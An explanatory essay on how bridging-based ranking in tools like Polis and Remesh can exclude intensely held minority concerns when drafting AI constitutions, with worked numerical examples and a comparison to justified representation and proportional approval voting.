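# How bridging-based aggregation loses intensely held minority concerns

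## What bridging rules select and how a minority concern can drop out

Bridging ranks statements by their support among people who otherwise disagree. A statement that two opposed camps both accept outranks one that only the larger camp likes. Public bodies and peacebuilders use bridging to find common ground in large online consultations. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit, used it to help write an AI constitution, a list of principles that developers use to train or guide a model. Ranking by breadth of support puts small groups at a disadvantage. A rule about screen readers may matter a great deal to blind participants and hardly at all to anyone else. If most other people pass on it or vote it down, it finishes near the bottom even if every blind participant supports it.

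### How a Polis conversation runs

Much of the practice of bridging developed around Polis, an open-source web application begun in 2012. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe in *Polis* (2021), an organiser writes a prompt, which can be as general as "What problems are you facing?", and may add a few seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can write their own statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Colin Megill, one of the founders, has said that Polis leaves out replies because clicking takes far less effort than writing an answer, so more people take part, and because votes without replies form a table that a computer can analyse (Connor, *Computing consensus*, 2026).

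In that table each participant has a row and each statement a column, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where a participant hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in the average vote on that statement. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. It divides the map into two to five clusters, the opinion groups, choosing the number that gives the cleanest separation. The axes don't represent any particular statement or variable, as the University of Melbourne notes in *The Polis visualisation*, and the clustering doesn't take account of anyone's religion, age or disability.

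At the end, the organiser gets a report and can sort its statements in several ways, including by group-aware consensus (GAC). This is Polis's bridging score, which multiplies the opinion groups' agreement rates together. The report also lists the statements that set each opinion group apart from everyone else.

Polis had its first large test in national policy in Taiwan in 2015, where one of the conversations was about Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The voters fell into two opinion groups, one favourable to Uber and one hostile. A call to shut the service down immediately was typical of the hostile group and got little support from the other. But both groups strongly favoured liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services in general.

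A developer would want such a list for an AI constitution because the constitution is also a set of short sentences in ordinary language, so an editor can take the top statements, merge the duplicates and rewrite them as instructions. A model's users also hold opposing views, and a company that must defend its rules to all of them has reason to prefer rules that no large camp rejects. But in Taiwan, face-to-face dialogue and legislation followed the online vote. A statement that is not selected for an AI constitution has no such later stage unless the developer creates one.

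### The purpose of bridging

Polis is older than the general theory of bridging. Ovadya (2022) set out that theory for social media in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, which expanded an earlier post, the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). Platforms rank posts by expected engagement, which divisive posts attract, so politicians and journalists who need attention learn to produce them. In his view, showing the newest posts first would not solve this, because it favours whoever posts most. He proposed rewarding content that draws positive reactions from people on different sides, and he named Polis as a working example, alongside the Twitter feature that later became Community Notes. The term "bridging" has since widened, and *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, applies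 it to any ranking method that helps build understanding and trust across divides, whether it ranks posts, policy proposals or candidates for office.

Ovadya feared that a society could split into camps so hostile that its democracy stopped working. A method designed for that problem identifies large divides, and a group of 2 percent rarely creates one.

The designers of Polis nevertheless present GAC as a safeguard for minorities. A statement scores highest when every opinion group tends to agree with it, and Small and colleagues say that this helps "protect from tyranny of the majority and respect minority dissent". Suppose that 80 of 100 participants belong to one opinion group and 20 to another. If the organiser only counts agree votes, the 80 can fill the list with statements that the 20 detest. GAC prevents this because near-total rejection by the 20 pulls a statement's score towards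 zero, however many of the 80 approve.

The score can even favour the smaller group. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) consider opinion groups of 70 and 30 percent and a statement that 60 percent of all participants approve. If 60 percent of each group approves it, the Polis score is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves it but only 43 percent of the larger group does, the score rises to 0.43, the highest possible with 60 percent overall approval.

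### The power to include and the power to block

The 20 participants in the first example have gained the power to block, which means they can keep a statement they reject out of the final list. They have gained much less of the power to include, which means getting a statement they want onto the list. The other 80 can also block the minority's favourite rule, even without opposing it. Polis counts a pass as a vote when it calculates agreement rates, so a large group that passes on a statement lowers the agreement rate nearly as much as one that disagrees.

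All this assumes that the minority has its own opinion group, and many minorities do not. Disabled people and the members of most religions disagree among themselves about politics, so their votes on other matters spread them across the opinion groups. If blind participants make up 2 percent of each group and all of them reject a statement that everyone else approves, agreement in each group is still 98 percent, and the statement stays near the top. A scattered minority therefore has almost no power to block a statement or get one included, and a prejudice against it shared by left and right would count as common ground.

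The map makes scattering more likely because it omits most of the variation in the votes. In the Uber conversation, its first axis captured 22 percent of that variation and its second 6.2 percent, leaving out more than 70 percent. Some of the omitted variation is surely noise, but it will also include most of what distinguishes a small group that votes differently on only three or four statements out of a hundred.

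Organisers can avoid this by naming the groups themselves. On Remesh, a platform with a similar purpose, they typically do so in advance, for instance as Israelis and Palestinians, and the score is the lowest approval rate among those groups. An organiser could also name disabled participants as a group, but would have to think of it beforehand.

### Five points at which a concern can be lost

A concern may never enter the conversation because nobody who holds it takes part. The Taiwanese organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertising to reach people of different regions and genders, but this does little to ensure a range of disabilities or faiths. Polis also removes anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because such people would clump in the middle of the map. In the Uber analysis, 1,238 participants remained after this step. Someone who struggles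 with the page and gives up after six votes is therefore left out of every opinion group.

Moderators can also remove the statement or fold it into another. They kept 98 of the nearly 200 statements about Uber and rejected the rest as unclear, irrelevant or already covered. Rejecting statements as already covered is especially risky for a small group. For example, "AI should describe images for blind users" looks like a repeat of "AI should be accessible to everyone", but a moderator who keeps only the second loses the specific request. Small and colleagues advise lighter moderation now than in 2015, when the software could not yet choose which statements to show first. They acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis depends on well-meaning moderators.

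Choosing which statements to show first can also mean that too few people see some of them. Polis picks the next statement at random, but gives more weight to statements that a larger share of voters agreed with, that a smaller share passed on, or that help to place people on the map. If two statements have 20 votes each and are otherwise equal, but 16 voters agreed with one and 2 with the other, the published formula makes the popular one about 32 times as likely to come up next. New statements get a boost, but most of it is gone by the twentieth vote. If most early voters pass on a statement about an unfamiliar disability, it may never reach the people who would have backed it.

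Exposure varies a good deal in practice. In a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, the statement with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement received 147 agree or disagree votes, while the statement with the third-highest ratio received 676, according to Connor's figures. This may be because statements had unequal odds of being shown, or because some were submitted after many participants had left.

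A statement that gets past all this can still score low, but that alone doesn't remove it from the report. Suppose 45 of the 50 people in one opinion group agree with a statement, and only 15 of the 150 people outside it do. Polis would estimate that members are about eight times as likely to agree as outsiders, which makes the statement a strong candidate for that group's list of distinctive views. The concern disappears when someone sorts all the statements by GAC, as ICIP advises facilitators to do when they want common ground, and copies out only the top twenty. That cut is a human decision, and an organiser could also read the groups' own lists. But this helps only a minority that has its own opinion group, because a scattered minority has no such list.

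Finally, the ballot does not record intensity, meaning how much a statement matters to the voter. One person clicks agree because the rule determines whether she can use the product at all, another clicks agree because the statement sounds kind, and both votes are recorded as +1. No method of counting approval votes can recover this difference. Small and colleagues concede that Polis does poorly at setting priorities, and in 2021 they listed an option for participants to mark a statement as important to them as future work.

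### Criticism of consensus-seeking software

Clyde (2022) raised an early objection in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, a reply to Ovadya's original post. Clyde doubts that any single number can measure the health of a democracy, and he expects a system that optimizes hard enough for one to treat disagreement as a fault. He asks whether climate campaigners should have to soften bad news to be heard. He also points out that members of a citizens' assembly think their opinions through, whereas people who receive an algorithm's ranking have not deliberated.

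Clyde offers no data and had social media feeds in mind, but the point about softening also applies to lists of rules. Someone writing a statement for a minority has an incentive to word it so broadly that it contains no specific demand. Ovadya granted in his longer report that heavy-handed bridging might "hamper necessary activism and advocacy". He defends bridging on the grounds that every ranking rewards some kind of behaviour, and that representative panels of citizens could decide which kind to reward. That is a fair answer to people who prefer engagement ranking, but a weaker one to a group whose problem is the bridging list itself.

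ICIP, which is sympathetic to the method, also says that ranking by approval across groups can push ambiguous statements to the top, because people agree more readily on a harmonious future than on the clauses of a peace agreement.

Connor, an anthropologist of language at Leiden University, objects to the word "consensus". In older theories of deliberation, people reach consensus by arguing with one another. She contends that the makers of Polis apply the word to a pattern that an algorithm finds in separate clicks, producing "illusions of consensus". Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told her that his group gave up on Polis after one trial, partly because the statements it presented as consensus had no substantive connection. Her study draws on talks, papers, press coverage, public voting data and this one organiser's experience. The Computational Democracy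 Project, the non-profit behind Polis, did not answer her. Her argument is mainly about what a bridging list means, and she does not measure how minorities fare.

One of her comparisons does suggest what kind of concern wins. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), the Polis team had Claude write statements likely to gain consensus in Bowling Green, and Connor sets six of them beside the ten residents' statements with the best ratio of agree to disagree votes. Claude's are bland appeals to compromise and shared prosperity. The residents accuse cable companies of price gouging and want officials to abstain from voting on projects in which they have connections. Broad agreement evidently does not require vagueness. But five of the residents' ten statements concern cable or internet service and two concern traffic, which are problems that nearly everyone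 in a town runs into. (The ranking here is by raw agreement, and GAC might order the statements differently.)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have asked whether Polis, the Project's own tool, is for surveying a population or for developing consensus, and the question remains unsettled. The difference matters greatly to a small group, because a survey can report a view held by 3 percent of participants, but that view is of little use in developing consensus.

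Blair and colleagues criticize Polis and Remesh more narrowly, for relying on a single division of the participants, which can miss other important splits. They would score each statement across many divisions, one for every other statement, each separating the participants who approve that other statement from those who do not. A statement about prayer would then create its own division, and believers scattered across the Polis map would count as one side of it. But the final score is an average over all the divisions, perhaps hundreds, so this one may have little effect.

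## How bridging formulas score a small group's statement

Polis and Remesh both calculate a single score for a statement from the share of each group that agrees with it, but they combine those shares differently.

### The Polis and Remesh scores

Polis first estimates how likely a member of an opinion group is to agree with a statement s:

P(s) = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

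GAC is the product of these estimates across all the opinion groups:

GAC(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₖ(s)

The extra 1 and 2 prevent division by zero and set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted. They hardly change the estimate for a group with hundreds of votes, but they weaken the effect of opposition from a very small group. If only two members have voted on a statement and both disagree, the estimate is 1/4, so their objection cuts the score to a quarter of what the other groups gave it. Without the extra 1 and 2, the score would be zero.

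According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the product of the groups' agreement rates tends to favour statements with 70 to 80 percent support in every group. For example, a statement with 75 percent support in each of three groups scores 0.42. A statement with 95 percent support in two large groups and 40 percent in a small one scores 0.36, although more people agree with it overall.

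Remesh uses only the lowest agreement rate. If a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees with s, a₂ the share of the second, and so on, then

Remesh(s) = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used this score to draft guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring responses into clauses, which the organisers revised with advice from experts and the public. The finished guidelines had 75 to 81 percent support overall and at least 70 to 75 percent in every reported demographic group.

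Those groups covered age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, but not disability. They were also broad. One results screen from the vaccine dialogue divides 273 participants into 152 who are religious and 121 who aren't. If 12 of the 152 belonged to one small faith and all 12 rejected a response, agreement among religious participants would fall by at most 8 percentage points.

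### Why Polis rarely puts a small minority in its own group

Polis draws its two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the direction in which participants' votes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. A small minority's votes have little effect on either direction.

In a hypothetical conversation with 1,000 voters, 600 people vote one way and 400 the other on 40 statements. On three statements about accessibility, 100 disabled voters agree and the other 900 disagree. If variance is the measure of spread, the divide between the 600 and the 400 contributes 38.4 and the accessibility divide contributes 1.1. A divide over just two evenly split statements would contribute 2.0 and take the second of the map's two axes, leaving none for the accessibility divide.

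Even if accessibility became the second axis, the disabled voters might not form one cluster. Suppose 60 of them side with the 600 on the other issues and 40 side with the 400. On the map, each of the 60 would be 3.5 units from the non-disabled voters in their own camp and more than 12 units from the disabled voters in the other camp.

Missing votes make the pattern even fainter. In the median Polis conversation in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, participants cast only 15.5 percent of the possible votes, according to Blair and colleagues. At that rate, about 60 of the 100 disabled voters would not vote on any of the three accessibility statements. The software would fill in the average vote for them, which is close to the majority's view. This pulls them towards the centre of the map. The software corrects for that by moving people with fewer votes outwards, but it cannot recover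 their missing opinions.

Polis then finds its two to five clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre. It measures how well the clusters are separated with the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own cluster and to the others. To keep the display steady, the software changes the number of clusters only after the new number has come out best four times in a row. Because Polis allows at most five clusters, a dozen small minorities in one conversation cannot each have their own.

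The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups, and that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns. The Project uses k-means because the results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret. It also points out that GAC can change a good deal when the groups do. A minority's influence therefore depends partly on a technical choice that participants never see.

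### A worked example with 1,000 voters

Suppose Polis has divided 1,000 voters into group A, with 600 members, and group B, with 400. Of the 100 disabled voters, 60 are in A and 40 are in B. For simplicity, everyone votes on every statement, and the calculation leaves out the extra 1 and 2.

Consider three proposed rules for an AI model:

- The access rule, statement s, requires the model's products to work with screen readers. All 100 disabled voters approve it, and so do a tenth of the other 900.
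- The honesty rule tells the model not to deceive people. It has 90 percent approval among disabled and non-disabled voters alike.
- The speed rule tells the model to leave out image descriptions so that it can answer faster. Among non-disabled voters 95 percent approve it, but only 5 percent of disabled voters do.

In group A, 60 disabled voters and 54 others approve the access rule, which makes 114 out of 600, or 0.19. In group B, 40 disabled voters and 36 others approve it, which makes 76 out of 400, also 0.19. The rule's Polis score is the product of these two shares, 0.19 × 0.19, or 0.036, while the honesty rule scores 0.81.

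Now suppose the 100 disabled voters form a third group, either because they voted alike on many statements or because the organiser defined them as one.

| Rule | Polis score, groups A and B | Polis score, disabled voters separate | Remesh score, groups A and B | Remesh score, disabled voters separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.045 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
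| Access | 0.036 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

With their own group, the disabled voters can block a rule. The speed rule, which had nearly matched the honesty rule, now has almost no chance of selection. But the access rule is still last on the Polis score, which is now 0.1 × 0.1 × 1. The final 1 is the unanimous support of the people the rule is for, but multiplying by 1 can't raise the product of the other two numbers. On the Remesh score, the access rule passes the speed rule, but only because the speed rule has fallen further.

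To match the honesty rule's Polis score, the access rule would need approval from 89 percent of non-disabled voters when the disabled voters are spread across A and B, and 85 percent when they have their own group. With their own group, disabled voters therefore need about four percentage points less approval from other voters to get a rule included. A separate group does not help them on the Remesh score, because the access rule would then need 90 percent approval in each of the other groups.

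Multiplying by another number below 1 lowers almost every Polis score, so scores from different numbers of groups are comparable only by rank. A statement with 80 percent support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The access rule's fall from 0.036 to 0.01 is therefore not itself a loss. The rule even rises slightly relative to some statements, such as one with 20 percent support in every group, which would score above it with two groups (0.04 to 0.036) and below it with three (0.008 to 0.01). The speed rule's fall is a real loss, because it drops below a statement that only half of each group supports.

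In theory, the 100 could get the access rule included by blocking more popular statements. If they all disagreed with the honesty rule, that rule would score about 0.008 with the extra 1 and 2 back in the formula, just below the access rule. But they would have to vote this way on nearly every popular statement, including many they like, and Polis has no replies they could use to organise this.

### What happens as organisers name more groups

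Under the Remesh score, each additional group can only lower a statement's score or leave it unchanged. If an organiser names every minority in advance and there are 30 of them, each can block the others' rules, so a rule that matters only to blind people has to win over the other 29 groups.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, when they used Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They warn that when the groups include divisions by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridges the main conflict can drop out because one subgroup seems to dislike it. The subgroup may not actually dislike it, since participants vote on only some statements and software predicts their other votes. The researchers therefore also selected statements with the method X uses for Community Notes,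 which doesn't need named groups, and kept those that either method chose.

The lowest rate suited their purpose well for the main conflict, because they expected unequal numbers from the different sides and didn't want the largest to dominate. The Remesh score ignores group size, so a small delegation's rejection counts as much as a large one's. The final joint statements had at least 84 percent agreement on every side. A side in a peace process may need above all to know that nobody can issue a statement in its name that it rejects, and the power to block provides that. Disabled users of an AI model have a different need, because they want something added.

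### Equal numbers or equal rates

The Polis and Remesh scores can rank the same two statements in opposite orders. In the earlier example from Blair and colleagues, with groups of 70 and 30 people, each statement had 60 approvers. The first had 42 in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, and the second had 30 in each. The Polis score was 0.36 for the first statement and 0.43 for the second. The Remesh score is 0.60 for the first and 0.43 for the second.

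If x people in the larger group and y in the smaller approve a statement, its Polis score is (x ÷ 70) × (y ÷ 30), or xy ÷ 2,100. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so for a fixed total of approvers the Polis score is highest with equal numbers in each group. If the smaller group has too few members for that, the score is highest when all of them approve. For the same total, the Remesh score is highest when the two groups' approval rates are equal, because any difference puts one rate below the overall average. The paper proves both results and describes the Polis score as counting connections, meaning pairs of approvers from different groups.

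This gives members of a small group extra weight on the Polis score, but only for statements that others also like. When the disabled voters have their own group, one more approval from them adds 5.4 times as much to the honesty rule's score as one more from the 540 remaining members of group A. For the access rule, however, one more approval from group A would raise the score nearly twice as much as the last disabled voter's approval does, so its campaigners would do better to persuade outsiders than to bring in more disabled supporters.

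The choice of formula may matter less than the choice of groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the lowest rate as its bridging score and reports that it closely tracks the product in four Polis datasets, each with two opinion groups. In the worked example, both formulas put the honesty rule first under either grouping, and they rank the other two rules differently only when the disabled voters have their own group.

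### Pairwise disagreement

Blair and colleagues average a statement's score over the many divisions among voters that the other statements create, and they show that any score meeting three conditions must have this form. The score from two combined sets of statements must be the average of the scores from each set, weighted by size, and the score must not change when voters swap identities or when every voter is duplicated. The condition on identities is standard in voting theory, but it also prevents the score from giving special weight to a blind voter's approval of a rule about screen readers.

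The paper then proposes two ways to score a statement on each division. One is pairwise disagreement, which builds on the Polis score. Suppose that a share w of all voters approve some other statement y. If a₁ is the approval rate of s among those voters and a₂ is its rate among the rest, the score for that division is

4 × a₁w × a₂(1 − w)

This counts pairs of people who both approve s but disagree about y. The 4 makes the highest possible value 1. When the paper averages over all the divisions, the result simplifies, up to a constant factor, to

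(share of voters who approve s)² × (average disagreement among those who approve it)

where the disagreement between two people is the fraction of statements on which their votes differ.

This formula helps scattered minorities in one way, because disabled voters who disagree about everything else count as a diverse set of supporters, but squaring the approval share outweighs this advantage. The access rule has 190 approvers and the honesty rule has 900, so the squares are 0.036 and 0.81. If both sets of supporters are equally diverse, the honesty rule scores 22 times as high. The access rule would match that score only if its supporters disagreed with one another 22 times as much as the honesty rule's supporters. If only the 100 disabled voters approved the access rule, it could never score above 0.01, however diverse they were.

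Harmonic pairwise disagreement, a variant in the same paper, multiplies diversity by the approval share without squaring it. This cuts the gap between the two rules' scores from a factor of 22 to less than 5, but the access rule still loses by a wide margin.

Pairwise disagreement also takes away most of a small minority's power to block, partly because of the factor 4w(1 − w). This factor is 1 for an even division, 0.36 when 10 percent of voters are on one side, and 0.08 when 2 percent are. A division between a small minority and everyone else therefore counts for little in the average.

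The other part is a deliberate choice about how to treat people who disapprove. The Polis score is higher when all the opponents of a statement are in one large group than when they are spread over two. Blair and colleagues note that this is defensible, but that research on veto rights supports treating a large, united body of opponents as a reason for concern. They leave the dispute open and require that only the approvers' positions affect the score. The fact that most of the speed rule's opponents are disabled therefore barely lowers its score. This neutrality is reasonable in a general theory but protects minorities poorly.

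### The p-mean scores

The paper's other proposal builds on the Remesh score and has an adjustable setting, p:

(w × a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) × a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula gives the overall approval rate. As p falls, the lower of the two rates counts for more, and at minus infinity the formula becomes the Remesh score. At p = 0, where the expression above is undefined, the score is a₁ʷ × a₂¹⁻ʷ. The final score is again an average over all the divisions.

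The following figures apply the formula to a single division, with the 100 disabled voters on one side and everyone else on the other:

| Setting | Access rule | Speed rule | Honesty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, overall approval | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| p = 0 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| p = −1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| p = −∞, lowest rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Lowering p makes it easier for the disabled voters to block the speed rule and slightly harder for them to get the access rule included. The access rule cannot score above 0.19 at any permitted value of p, because a p-mean score with p at or below 1 cannot exceed the overall approval rate.

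The block is also much weaker in the full score than in this table. Suppose that only one of 100 divisions separates disabled voters from the rest, and that the speed rule has 86 percent approval on both sides of each of the other 99. Even with the lowest-rate setting, the rule's average falls only from 0.86 to 0.852. Averaging over so many divisions does make the scores more stable, and in the paper's tests both new scores held up better than GAC when many votes were missing.

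Values of p above 1 would favour concentrated support. At p = 2 the access rule would score 0.33 on this division, and at infinity, where only the higher rate counts, it would score 1. Blair and colleagues exclude these values because they score a statement higher when its supporters are less evenly spread, which is the opposite of bridging. The design therefore rules out the power to include at every permitted value of p.

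All of these scores also rate a statement without regard to what else is on the list. If the top ten rules all please the same 900 people, the formula doesn't raise the eleventh rule's score to compensate. Justified representation instead evaluates the whole list by checking whether it leaves any sufficiently large group with nothing.

### What an approval vote leaves out

Even if the access rule matters ten times as much to each disabled voter as the honesty rule matters to anyone, each disabled voter still clicks agree once. The table of votes doesn't change, so the map, the groups and every score in this section stay the same.

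The omission can reverse the result. If each approval stands for one unit of benefit, except that a disabled voter gains ten units from the access rule, then the access rule brings 1,090 units (1,000 to disabled voters and 90 to others) and the honesty rule brings 900. This calculation assumes that one person's benefit can be compared with another's, which is hard to establish. An approval vote has the same problem, because counting each approval equally is also a way of comparing people.

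Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't separate ideological distance from issue salience (how much an issue matters to a voter) or from strategic voting. All three affect the formula only through differences in the table of votes.

Passes give some indication of intensity, since people may pass on a rule because it doesn't affect them. Suppose that of the 810 voters who don't approve the access rule, 630 pass and 180 disagree. Polis includes the passes in its total and scores the rule at 0.036. If it counted only agree and disagree votes, the agreement rate in each group would be 51 percent and the score would be 0.26. The rule would still score below the honesty rule, but much higher than before, and the change needs no new ballot. However, a statement that almost everybody passed on could then score well on a handful of votes.

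Blair and colleagues calculate their scores from approvals and disapprovals alone and treat skipped statements as missing. They justify this by assuming that everyone is equally likely to vote on a statement. If the people most affected by a rule are also the most likely to vote on it, that assumption fails and the calculation overstates the rule's support in the whole population, which may benefit a small group.

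Remesh collects somewhat more information. Besides collecting agree votes, it shows participants pairs of responses and asks which they prefer (Konya et al., 2023). A disabled voter can thus show that she prefers the access rule to the honesty rule, but not by how much, and the bridging score uses only the agree votes. The All Our Ideas platform relies entirely on such pairs, and Small and colleagues consider it better than Polis for setting priorities among ideas that people broadly support. But if the rule that more people prefer wins, 900 mild preferences for the honesty rule still outnumber 100 strong ones for the access rule.

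A ballot that recorded how strongly voters felt would add the missing information. On a scale from 0 to 10, the disabled voters could give the access rule 10, while its other supporters gave it 1 and all the supporters of the honesty rule gave that rule 1. The totals would then match the benefits, at 1,090 for the access rule and 900 for the honesty rule. The Polis team's idea of letting participants mark a statement as important to them is a simpler version with only one extra level.

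The usual objection is that people can exaggerate. On this ballot, the honesty rule would overtake the access rule if 22 of its 900 supporters wrote 10 when their true score was 1, and nothing on the ballot discourages them from doing so. If everyone exaggerated, each approval would count as 10 and the totals would be 1,900 and 9,000, in the same proportion as the original approval votes. Anyone who still answered honestly would be worst off, because their moderate scores would count for less than the inflated ones.

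Giving each person a fixed budget of points discourages exaggeration. If each person has ten points to divide among all the rules, anyone who puts all ten on the honesty rule has none left for the others. The 100 disabled voters could put all their points on the access rule, giving it 1,000, while people with many mild preferences would spread theirs thinly. Voters may still act strategically by withholding points from a rule they expect to win without them.

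A better ballot also wouldn't solve the problem if the formula stayed the same. We can divide the honest scores from the 0 to 10 ballot by ten, average them within each group and multiply the averages, as Polis does with agreement rates. When the disabled voters are spread across A and B, the access rule wins with 0.012 to the honesty rule's 0.008. When they have their own group, the access rule loses again, with 0.0001 to 0.0007. Their strong support raises only their own group's average, and the product still depends on the low averages in the other two groups.

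A strongly held demand can also be unfair. Under a points budget, 100 people who strongly wanted a rule against some religious minority could raise its score as much as the disabled voters raised the access rule's. An organiser who wanted to count intensity would therefore need to give the targeted group some way to block that rule.

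## What justified representation would guarantee instead

The standards for judging a whole list come from research on elections that fill several seats at once. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) observed that choosing k statements from agree and disagree votes is equivalent to electing a k-member committee by approval vote. The statements are the candidates, and the final list is the committee.

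Plain approval voting selects the k statements with the most agree votes, so a narrow majority can fill every place. Researchers who study committee elections have defined several standards that rule this out, each based on a quota.

### Justified representation

With n participants and k places on the list, the quota is n/k. If 100 people are choosing ten statements, the quota is 10, so a tenth of the voters can claim one of the ten places. A group is cohesive if there is at least one statement that all its members approve. Justified representation (JR), which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that in every cohesive group of at least n/k people, at least one member approves something on the list.

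*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 people and a list with room for ten statements. Sixty people approve the same ten red statements, and the other 40 approve the same ten blue ones. Approval voting picks all ten red statements. The 40 make up four quotas and agree completely, yet none of them approves anything on the list, so the list fails JR.

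Anyone with the full table of votes can check a list by crossing out every person who approves at least one statement on it. The list fails if a quota of the remaining people all approve some other statement. The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's religion or disability, because the votes define the groups. This helps scattered minorities in particular. Disabled voters who split between two opinion groups on everything else still form one cohesive group if they all approve the same rule.

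### Proportional and extended versions

JR is so weak that nine red statements and one blue statement would satisfy it, although 40 percent of the voters would then have only 10 percent of the list. Proportional JR guarantees more statements to larger groups. If a group contains ℓ quotas and its members agree on at least ℓ statements, the list must include at least ℓ statements that someone in the group approves. This guarantees four places to the 40 percent and six to the 60 percent.

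Proportional JR still leaves a loophole. Suppose the 40 consist of four teams of ten, and each team has a statement that only its members approve. A list of six red statements and those four satisfies proportional JR, because the 40 together approve four of its statements. But each of them approves only one. Extended JR requires at least one member of the group to approve ℓ statements on the list (here, four), so this list fails, and replacing the four team statements with four blue ones makes it pass.

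### Proportional approval voting

Proportional approval voting (PAV) is a method for finding such a list. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first statement on the list that she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on:

PAV score = sum over all voters of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j), where j is the number of statements on the list that the voter approves

The list with the highest total wins. In the red and blue example, that list has six red statements and four blue ones. Replacing a blue statement with a seventh red one would lose 40 × 1/4 = 10 points and gain 60 × 1/7 = 8.6. Replacing a red statement with a fifth blue one would lose 60 × 1/6 = 10 points and gain 40 × 1/5 = 8.

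PAV always satisfies extended JR. Unlike bridging, it adds less to a list's score for each further statement that the same people support. Finding the highest-scoring list can take far too long when there are many statements, but a faster version that swaps one statement at a time until no swap raises the score much also satisfies extended JR.

### When the access rule has a claim

In the earlier example with 1,000 voters, 100 of them disabled, an organiser who wants ten rules has a quota of 100, exactly the number of disabled voters. All 100 disabled voters approve the access rule, and so do 90 of the other 900. Suppose that there are also ten general rules, that all 900 non-disabled voters approve every one of them, and that nine are already on the list, leaving one place.

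If the disabled voters approve only the access rule, JR requires the organiser to include it. PAV also selects it, because it adds 109 points (100 × 1 from the disabled voters and 90 × 1/10 from its other supporters), while the tenth general rule adds 90 (900 × 1/10). On the Polis score, the access rule would have lost, with 0.036 against the general rule's 0.81.

If the disabled voters also approve the nine general rules on the list, the list satisfies JR and extended JR without the access rule. These voters contain one quota, so they are entitled to one statement, and they already have nine. Under PAV, the access rule now adds only 190 × 1/10 = 19 points, while the tenth general rule still adds 90.

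Far fewer than nine shared rules can reverse the result. If all 100 disabled voters approve just one of the nine general rules, the access rule adds 50 + 9 = 59 points under PAV and loses. PAV would keep the access rule on the list as long as fewer than 38 of them approved one of the nine. JR is more fragile, since it is satisfied for all 100 if even one of them approves a single general rule.

These criteria protect groups that would otherwise get nothing, but they don't protect every group's distinctive concern. In a consultation about AI rules, most minorities will already support many of the selected rules. Disabled people want an honest model as much as anyone does, but they also want to be able to use it. If a blind voter approves both the honesty rule and the access rule, her ballot counts them equally, so a criterion based only on approvals doesn't require that she get both.

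She could get both by hiding part of her opinion. If the 100 withheld their approval from the general rules, which the other 900 would get onto the list anyway, they would gain the access rule and lose only the tenth general rule. Under these criteria, people therefore gain by hiding views they share with the majority, which is awkward for a method meant to find out what people think.

Halpern and colleagues met the same problem in their data. In most of the Polis conversations they used, several statements had nearly universal approval, which made extended JR trivial to satisfy, so they removed every statement that more than 60 percent of participants approved. They suggest that this might also be appropriate in practice. An organiser could put the common ground on one list and use PAV to fill a second list from the contested statements. The access rule's 190 supporters would be numerous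 enough to have a claim if the second list had six places, which would set the quota at 167, but not if it had five, which would set it at 200. Even with six places, they would lose their claim under JR once 24 of them approved some other statement on the second list, because the remaining 166 would fall just short of the quota.

A group with 2 percent of the voters reaches the quota only if the list has at least 50 places. JR guarantees nothing to a group just below the quota, so 99 disabled voters out of 1,000 would have no claim to one of ten places even if they approved nothing else. Under PAV, which has no such cutoff, the access rule would beat the tenth general rule with as few as 83 disabled voters behind it if a tenth of the other voters also supported it.

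### Adding JR to a bridging list

An organiser can use JR and still rank comments by bridging. Revel and colleagues keep whatever score a platform already uses and look for the highest-scoring list that satisfies JR. Their shortcut first picks the comment with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats this with the remaining people until no comment has a quota of supporters among them. The score then decides the remaining places. When the disabled voters approve only the access rule, the shortcut picks one general rule, which covers the other 900 voters, and then the access rule, leaving eight places for bridging to fill.

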